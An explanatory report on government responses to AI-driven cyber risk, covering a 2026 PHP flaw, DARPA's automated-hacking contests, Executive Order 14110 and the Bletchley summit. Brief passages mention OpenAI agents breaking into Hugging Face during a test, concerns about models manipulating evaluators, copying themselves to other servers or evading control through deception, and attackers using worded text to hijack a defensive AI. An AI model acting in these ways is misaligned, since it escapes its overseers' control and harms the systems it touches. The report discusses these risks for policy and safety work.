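# Government responses to AI risk in cybersecurity, and the rise of AI safety summits

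## How AI changes computer attack and defence, and what governments can do

AI systems can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and help repair them. Governments have responded with research contests, public warnings, tests of new models, limits on who may use them, and international agreements. Much of the diplomacy has taken place at the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The systems that matter most here are frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

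In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change to software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects a machine only once someone has installed it. A vulnerability can exist for months before it is patched, as happened with a flaw in PHP that became public in October 2026.

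### One flaw, from discovery to repair

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of websites use it, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released patches for two related vulnerabilities. One arose when a web request reached its memory limit while PHP was still preparing data. PHP could then later read the incomplete data as if it were complete, corrupting the server's memory. On Apache web servers with default settings, an attacker could use this to run their own code without a password.

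The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of this flaw to 2024, when a developer noticed them while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. The security team suspected an attack might be possible but found no concrete way to carry one out. Every repair it considered had a drawback. One would break older software, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third needed changes to many extensions maintained by others. The work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

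On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. Whittaker credits AI with part of the progress from bugs that nobody could exploit in 2024 to working exploits. At this stage, AI helps attackers and defenders in much the same way, since a criminal with a comparable model could have run the same search and kept the results secret.

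Writing the patch took longer. The Foundation's developers made it their top priority from 11 August and eventually worked through weekends, but the release came 71 days after the report. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the faulty pattern could occur in many places in the code, and missing one would have meant another emergency release. AI helps the team check incoming reports and group those that share a cause, but a person makes each decision and works on each patch. AI-assisted research has also increased the number of reports. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

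A finished patch still has to reach the servers. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations, including Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, turn into the packages that people install. The team gave these distributors the patch early and in confidence, and helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepare filters for sites that would be slow to update. One distributor, Chainguard, published its patched versions more than six hours before the agreed time. That mattered because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. So AI also helps attackers once a patch is published, while each operator still has to find out which version a server runs, get the right package and restart the service.

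Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patch came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, when many servers were still running outdated versions. The feared wave of website hacks mostly did not come, but Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls in a campaign that hit targets in four countries.

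### Exposure time

The danger from a vulnerability depends less on how long it has existed than on how long attackers can use it. Exposure time measures this for a given machine:

exposure time = time until a fix is installed − time until a working exploit exists

Both times are counted from the day the flaw becomes known. If the fix arrives first, there is no exposure. The figures below are hypothetical.

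| Illustrative case | Working exploit exists | Operator installs the fix | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 20 | day 30 | 10 days |
| AI speeds up the exploit only | day 1 | day 30 | 29 days |
| AI also halves repair time | day 1 | day 15 | 14 days |

In the last row, the defenders work twice as fast as before but are still exposed for longer. To get back to ten days of exposure, they would have to install the fix by day 11, which means cutting repair time by almost two-thirds. But the attackers can gain at most one more day, while each further day the defenders cut from the repair time shortens the exposure by a day.

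Exposure is harder to measure in real cases. A working PHP exploit existed by 11 August, so a server patched on the day of release had been exposed for 71 days by the strict definition. As far as anyone knows, only the researchers and the people helping with the repair had the exploit for most of that time. Counting from the first recorded attack gives four days, and servers that nobody updated were exposed for longer on either count. The important date is when an attacker first has a working method, but defenders usually learn it late or not at all.

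### Whether AI favours attack or defence

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), published in June by the National Academies, examines how AI changes computer attack and defence. The National Academies are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science. Three American specialists wrote the text, drawing on the technical literature and on advice from people at Google, the University of California, Berkeley, and Texas Cyber Command, among others. Five outside reviewers commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse it. The project's terms ruled out formal findings and recommendations, so the text offers expert judgement.

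That judgement starts from an old asymmetry between attackers, who need only one way in, and defenders, who have to protect every machine and account all the time. AI reduces the steps and time needed for much of an attacker's work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, building exploits and tricking employees. It speeds up defence less, because someone has to check whether an alert is real, agree on a response with other teams, and install patches without breaking the systems that depend on the old code. The National Academies therefore expect attackers to gain in the near term. The PHP case fits this account, since a working attack was ready twelve days after the audit started and a patch took another 71 days, but one flaw in one project is weak evidence for a general rule.

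Over a longer period, they expect the advantage may pass to defenders, who can see their own systems from the inside as outside attackers cannot. An organisation that runs AI continuously over its own code and networks can find flaws, repair them and watch for intruders as a single process, and it gains more the better it knows its systems. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) goes further, describing a possible future in which AI finds and patches vulnerabilities before software ships, so the exposure time for those flaws would be zero.

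The Academies say this outcome depends on investment and incentives. Co-author Nadya Bliss, speaking to Galvin (2026) for *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, pointed to the early internet, when companies connected systems first and secured them later because security brought them little reward. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, an otherwise optimistic report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the best results from AI-enabled defence still come mostly from pilots and controlled settings. It also cites a warning from some experts that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of cases. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that unreliable AI favours attackers because they can better tolerate its failures. An attacker can try again when an agent fails, but a defensive agent that mistakenly shuts down a hospital's patient records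 causes the same kind of disruption as an attack.

Five months later, on 20 November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. It found that AI increases the reach and speed of familiar attacks and also makes defenders more efficient, but it did not say which side gains more. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign, which succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no second login check. AI made the scale of the campaign possible, but ordinary precautions would have stopped much of it.

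GAO set out 16 policy options under four goals: better guidance and practice, more research, control of AI tools throughout their use, and a stronger workforce. It does not rank them. Some would slow defenders down. For example, one would require a human to authorise any consequential action that an AI security tool starts, and another would keep unpredictable AI out of important functions until someone has certified it. Both would guard against the hospital's problem, but they would also work against the fast, continuous defence on which the Academies base their long-term hopes. Neither document settles how much speed a defender should give up for safety.

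GAO and the Academies both report that no widely accepted method exists for measuring how well AI attacks or defends, so neither could quantify the balance. An earlier literature review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. That still seems right for the field as a whole. For known flaws in widely used software, however, the case for a period of attacker advantage is stronger, because it rests on observable delays. The defenders' later advantage is a forecast that depends on work most organisations have yet to do.

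### What a government can do

Governments can try to delay attackers' exploits or speed up defenders' fixes. To delay exploits, they can restrict access to the most capable models or to the chips that run them. The National Academies think such limits may give defenders more time but doubt they will last, because comparable abilities spread through other developers and through open models that anyone can download. Officials can also test a model before release to learn what it can do, and defenders can use that warning to prepare.

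Most of the other tools help get flaws fixed. Governments can warn the public about a flaw, harden their own systems, and pay for work on systems whose owners lack money or staff. CSIS names open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities as most in need of help. Regulation can require companies to patch, report incidents or build safer products. It matters most for critical infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as power, water, hospitals and banking. Prosecution comes after the harm and works only against people the courts can reach. International coordination supports all of these tools, since flaws and attackers cross borders easily.

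Four agencies do much of the daily work in Britain, the United States and the European Union:

- The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations and helps them through serious incidents.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect critical infrastructure and can direct civilian federal agencies to fix their systems.
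- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and also protects military and classified systems. Its AI Security Center, which NSA (2025) dates to 2023, works on securing AI in those systems and in the defence industry.
- The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) supports member states with advice and exercises and helps their national response teams to share information.

In the PHP case, security agencies first issued warnings. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* urged British organisations to prepare for immediate updates, and NSA (2026) recommended the patches in an advisory. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) summarised the agencies' message on release day as patch at once or take systems offline. A week later, with attacks under way, CISA was still urging federal agencies to install the fix, according to *CISA urges federal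 agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (Kelly, 2026). An agency can publish a warning within hours, but how long systems stay exposed depends on how quickly thousands of administrators act on it.

### Misuse, loss of control and dependence on other countries

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for an attack, and the February campaign that GAO describes is a clear example. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably stop it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised concerns about loss of control because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

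Misuse by people and harm by AI agents acting on their own call for different tools. The threat of prison may deter a criminal but not an agent. Giving a model only to vetted users reduces misuse, but it does little to stop an agent from breaking out of its developer's own test environment. Testers can check for both problems before release if they plan for it. CSIS wants these tests to cover manipulating evaluators and self-copying to other servers, as well as hacking ability. Patching security holes helps against both. Some incidents have features of both problems. For example, an attacker can use carefully worded text to turn a company's defensive AI against the company. A person intends the harm, but the company sees a system that no longer keeps to its limits.

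Whichever danger a government is addressing, much of what it needs is in other countries. A German public body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, paid for the 2024 audit of PHP, and a French firm, Quarkslab, carried it out. An American AI company's programme led to the report that showed how serious the flaw was. When the patch was ready, OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that PHP's own team had no direct link to. The British authorities could tell organisations to prepare, but the patch had to come from an international project and the distributors who package its code.

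Access to models is even more concentrated. CSIS reports that in spring 2026 the leading American developers, including Anthropic with Mythos Preview, at first gave only trusted companies and parts of the US government access to their strongest models for cyber work. A ministry in Paris or New Delhi that wanted to search its own systems with one of those models had to ask an American company for permission.

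## Government work on AI and cybersecurity before the first summit, 2016 to October 2023

A decade before Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, the US government was running an open contest for machines that find and repair software flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, organised the contest.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

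DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014, with a budget that Communications of the ACM puts at $55 million. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each finalist had built a "cyber reasoning system" that had to compete without human help.

Every system received the same unfamiliar programs, usually 15 at a time, as machine code without the source code. Each system had to keep its own copies running, patch the flaws it found and attack its rivals' copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA (2014) described as "incompatible with any other software in the world", so attacks developed in the contest could do no harm outside it. DECREE also made the task easier by providing programs with only seven operating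 system services, far fewer than ordinary software uses.

A formula set the score for each program in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program broke or used too many resources. Security was 2 if no rival could prove a flaw in the program and dropped towards 1 if rivals could. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system's own attacks succeeded. The maximum score was 400 points. A system that left the program unchanged earned 200, or 100 if a rival had a working attack. A patch that closed the hole but halved availability also earned 100.

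Under these rules, a system could score fairly well by doing nothing. *The Only Winning Move*, by the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016), used DARPA's published data to estimate the score of an imaginary system that stayed idle throughout.

| Entrant | Total score |
|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 568,800 |
| Mayhem (first place) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second place) | 262,036 |
| Imaginary idle system | 258,500 |
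| Mechanical Phish (third place) | 254,452 |

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, because it was taking too long to receive data. By fuzyll's estimate, a hypothetical system that stayed idle would have beaten five of the seven finalists and won the $750,000 third prize. That estimate may be too generous, since some attacks perhaps failed only because every real opponent had already patched, and fuzyll did not audit the official scores. Mechanical Phish finished third even though it made more successful exploits than any other system, according to its team's paper, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*.

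Mayhem then played against some of the world's best human hackers in a separate tournament. The contest's manager, Mike Walker, told DARPA (2016) that any result better than last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last, though it was ahead of some human teams at times. DARPA had shown that a machine could find, exploit and patch flaws by itself in small programs it had never seen. It was still unclear whether a machine could do so in the software people use, and the scores gave little reason to trust its patches.

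### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem in August 2023 with its AI Cyber Challenge. By then, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could read and write code. The organisers planted flaws, modelled on old ones, in real open-source programs such as the network analyser Wireshark. Teams no longer attacked each other. They earned up to six points for patching a flaw and up to two for proving it existed, but submissions made at the very end earned only half the points.

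DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semifinal, and also found one real flaw, in the database SQLite3. Seven teams went on to the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In a year, the share of planted flaws found had risen from 37% to 86%, and the share patched from 25% to 68%. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63.

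The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25, with patches for 12, in *SoK* (2026). DARPA published its figures while still reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, which may explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues had access to the contest's database and the finalists' code, but many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

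DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison understates the cost per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of each successful submission, and finding and patching one flaw could take several. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, not counting engineers' time.

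The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, but fast patches were often wrong. To see how hard the repairs were, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler coding agents the same flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Many of the patches passed every automatic check, yet human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some stopped a crash without removing its cause, and one left an image with the wrong colours at its edges. Among the finalists, about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 23% of another team's. These error rates give PHP's maintainers good reason to keep a person in charge of every patch.

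Reliability mattered as much as technique. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Still, the contest systems found 22 planted flaws that had been missed by a conventional tool, which feeds programs altered inputs. The researchers attribute most of that improvement to language models.

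All seven teams had to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA offered another $1.4 million in prizes for using them on important programs. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 of the prize money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, while others wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department.

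Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the contest tools cost far less to run than Mythos. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which built one of them, said companies might unknowingly spend $50,000 or more searching their code with Claude. Even so, the free versions of the contest tools were designed for large cloud budgets, and Zhang and colleagues warn that individual maintainers need something that runs cheaply on a single machine.

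### The 2021 commission and early European plans

Between the two contests, American policymakers were considering how automated hacking would affect national security. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert commission on AI and defence. *Defending America in the AI Era*, part of the commission's final report in March 2021, listed faster cyber attacks among five threats. Machine-learning tools could already find vulnerabilities and hide malicious software, and the commission expected adversaries to use them at every stage of an attack.

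The commission wanted security agencies to collect the network data needed to train defensive AI, test that AI on a large and realistic scale, and share warnings at machine speed. It also proposed a joint centre for planning cyber defence. But it cautioned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure", so Congress also had to continue ordinary security reforms. Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security* counts more than 19 of the commission's recommendations, across all subjects, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021.

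The commission also asked for teams of testers to attack AI systems, mainly to learn whether an enemy could deceive or corrupt those systems. Its chapter on threats described a danger from adversaries building their own tools, rather than from criminals misusing an American company's product. The chapter did not propose measuring how well a new commercial model could hack, or requiring developers to tell the government.

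The EU's cybersecurity strategy of December 2020 proposed a network of security centres that would use AI to detect attacks early. The draft AI Act of April 2021 would have required high-risk AI systems to withstand attack, but it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Britain's National Cyber Strategy of December 2021 treated AI as one of the technologies that would determine the country's strength in cyberspace.

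### The company promises of July 2023

By 2023, the companies building general-purpose AI models were the obvious ones to ask about the models' hacking ability. In July, President Biden brought seven of them to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

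The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack each major new model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would check in particular whether a model could help find and exploit vulnerabilities, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also agreed to publish reports on their tests and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission.

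These commitments covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. Read literally, they excluded a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. Each company designed its own tests, and none promised to delay a release if the results were bad. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding rules.

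One CNAS analyst considered the voluntary commitments meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier models (CNAS, 2023). Another, Michael Depp, wrote that going beyond nonbinding statements would take action by Congress and an international agreement. Eight more companies signed on in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

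### Executive Order 14110

The first binding duty came from the president rather than Congress. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the category of a "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to meet all these conditions:

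- Its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from the data without people labelling it.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

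The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target; and evading human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent them.

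This definition depended on abilities that are hard to measure, especially before training is complete. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order therefore used the amount of computing as a substitute. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. It also applied to large computing clusters, those capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

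10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, 1,000 times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. It set no lower threshold for hacking, so a specialised hacking model could pose the danger described in the order's definition and still use too little computing to require a report.

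The order required the Commerce Department to impose the reporting duty within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report red-teaming results, including any tests of whether the model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The government could learn of a dangerous ability from these reports, but the reporting duty gave it no power to stop a release.

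The order also gave the defence and homeland security departments 180 days to each complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in important government software. It required regulators to assess at least once a year how AI might expose critical infrastructure to attack.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for both the computing threshold and the reporting duty. The AI policy database AGORA now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 again singled out models by their hacking ability, using classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reporting is no longer required, and developers give the government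 access to their models through a voluntary framework described in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

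## Why Britain called a summit, and what Bletchley Park settled, 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report only to the US government. Other governments also had to protect hospitals and banks from these models, but had no comparable way to learn what the models could do. Several international bodies already dealt with AI or computer security, but none brought together the United States, China and the leading AI companies.

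### The forums that already existed

The UN had held talks on computer security since 2004, covering how states should behave, for instance whether one country may attack another's power grid in peacetime. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had agreed principles for AI in 2019. France and Canada had started the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments and outside experts carried out joint studies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating an AI treaty. The G7 group of large democracies launched its own work on AI, the Hiroshima process, after its May 2023 summit in that city.

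| Forum | Speed | Members in 2023 | Subject | Part played by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber talks | Five-year mandate (2021 to 2025), decisions by consensus | All UN member states | How states behave in cyberspace | One state's objection could keep a company out of formal sessions |
| OECD | About a year to write its 2019 principles | 38 countries, without China | All AI | Company experts advised |
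| Global Partnership on AI | Yearly programmes of studies | 28 countries and the EU, without China | Responsible use of AI | Company experts joined working groups |
| Council of Europe | Two years of treaty talks (2022 to 2024) | 46 European states; the US and others also took part | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Observed, but did not draft |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Five months | Seven countries and the EU | The most advanced AI systems | Commented, but did not negotiate |
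| Bletchley summit | Five months from announcement to meeting | 28 countries and the EU, with China | Frontier models | Attended, and joined a statement on testing |

The Hiroshima process came closest to what Britain wanted. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 announced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, as Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* records. In the code, the G7 asked developers to test their models before and after release for dangers including the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It also asked them to guard model weights against theft, publish reports on what their systems could do, and share information about incidents. Compliance was voluntary, and the G7 had no regular way to see who followed the code until the OECD opened a reporting system, also voluntary, in February 2025.

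Membership explains the new forum better than speed does, since the G7 took about as long to write its code as Britain took to arrange a summit. Of the other bodies in the table, China belonged only to the UN, where talks moved slowly and companies had little part. The G20 included China, but it also included Russia, and its agenda covered the whole world economy. By calling its own meeting, Britain could choose the guests, the subject and the date. But the summit had no permanent staff or rules, and its success depended on the host.

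In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) add that no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. That goes too far, since the Hiroshima code also addressed those systems, and some of the paper's writers worked for Google DeepMind, which took part in the summit. They argue more convincingly that including every country gives a meeting more legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

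### Why Britain offered to host

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI, but nothing came of it for five years. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). All three also signed a public statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

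Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave two reasons for holding it in Britain: the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, and it could act more quickly outside the EU. The announcement referred to working with "likeminded allies" and did not mention inviting China.

A week before the meeting, Sunak (2023) set out the case more fully in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that they were competing to build the best models fastest. He argued that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework", especially since only a government could properly assess a risk to national security. He warned that criminals might use AI for cyber attacks and that terrorists might use it to spread fear on a greater scale.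 But he did not want to legislate for a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He proposed that the government learn to test models itself, and that countries first agree on what the risks were. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring Britain jobs and investment.

Observers saw political motives for the summit. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill thought the prime minister was partly considering his legacy, and that post-Brexit Britain would want to offer a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound" EU. In June, Morningstar's *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* reported that Sunak wanted Britain to host a future global AI regulator, though Britain never did. The New Statesman asked whether the country was becoming another Geneva or Reykjavik, where larger powers meet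 to settle matters between themselves.

These motives are compatible with the official ones. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain had neither America's hold over the companies nor the EU's power to set terms for a large market. Its expertise and its ability to invite others to a summit were among its few means of influence.

### The argument over China

By September the guest list included China. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. The week before, Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had argued that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, later wrote asking him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead.

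The objection was particularly strong in cybersecurity, because Sunak was proposing to discuss AI-assisted cyber attacks with a government that his own officials accused of sponsoring cyber attacks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts how Britain and its allies blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, and how Britain barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks.

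Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, replied that the talks would cover safety and would not involve sharing advances in the technology, "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies" (City AM, *UK minister*). Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC who attended the summit, argued on practical grounds in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out would not slow its AI development, and that no set of rules could be called global without Beijing's signature.

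Two days before the summit, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw because the United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips. President Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative opposing such barriers the day after the controls were tightened. China did attend, and it signed the declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, later called the invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

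The organisers invited China to only some of the talks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "twin tracks" in the summit series, one for a large group that included China and one for a smaller group centred on US allies. At Bletchley, the large group agreed the declaration on 1 November, and the smaller group discussed testing on 2 November.

### The Bletchley Declaration

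Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, the larger European states, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. Russia did not sign. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The central passage of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concerns frontier models and some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Their stated reason was that nobody fully understood the models' abilities, so those abilities were hard to predict.

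That reason would apply in any field, and the declaration does not explain why these two stood out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the meeting's scope, gives as its example of misuse a malicious person who gets help from AI with a biological or cyber attack. In both fields, a shortage of skill has limited how many people can do serious damage, and a general-purpose model could make that skill easier to acquire. Biden's order had singled out the same two dangers two days earlier. The declaration does not define how much hacking ability would be too much, or mention using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, which DARPA had by then been funding for nine years.

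The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. It set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty, so a government could sign it and change nothing at home. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate, and they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". The declaration said developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful abilities. Martin thought the event was really a conference, and that calling it a "summit" had wrongly led people to expect leaders to haggle over a binding text until four in the morning.

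Ritchie and colleagues call the Bletchley Declaration the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global AI risk. Signing it required little of governments, so their signatures are weak evidence of agreement. But later negotiators could point to a text in which the United States and China had both named hacking as a danger of frontier models.

The scientific half of the agenda produced a more tangible result, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

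### Government testing and two new institutes

The group that met on 2 November consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China was not part of it. In a press release, the British government called the result a "ground-breaking plan" for testing. Gill listed an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the summit's achievements.

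The agreed text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than either description. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests for dangers to national security and society, which should take place before and after a model's release. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to build the ability to run these tests, and to share results with countries where the model would be used, if they could do so safely. No company promised to hand over a particular model, and governments gained no power to delay a release. The text still went further than the White House commitments of July, because governments now expected outside tests of the most capable models and intended to take part in them.

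Britain already had a taskforce that could do this work. The government had put £100 million into it in the spring of 2023, originally to build the country's own AI capabilities and encourage their use. After the June announcement, Sunak shifted its focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

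The United States founded its own institute the same week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it at the summit, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. Hardman wrote in the Spectator that Sunak had hoped for a single institute. Some in London felt upstaged, particularly after Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a separate speech on AI in the city. Martin instead saw a smaller country's meeting pushing a superpower to act.

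The British institute started with more money and a staff already in place. The American institute's advantage was that most of the leading companies were American and had to report to Washington under Biden's order. Neither institute could force a company to let it test a model. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, later said the British testers were "just instantly running large-scale tests" once they had access. That is good evidence of their skill, but it comes from a company that had chosen to let them in. In 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* described the institutes as the most concrete outcome of the process, but noted that they were not regulators.

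### The secure development guidelines

On 27 November, less than four weeks after the summit, the NCSC and CISA published advice on how to build AI systems that attackers cannot easily subvert. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, 21 other agencies and ministries joined them, and together they represented 18 countries. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors.

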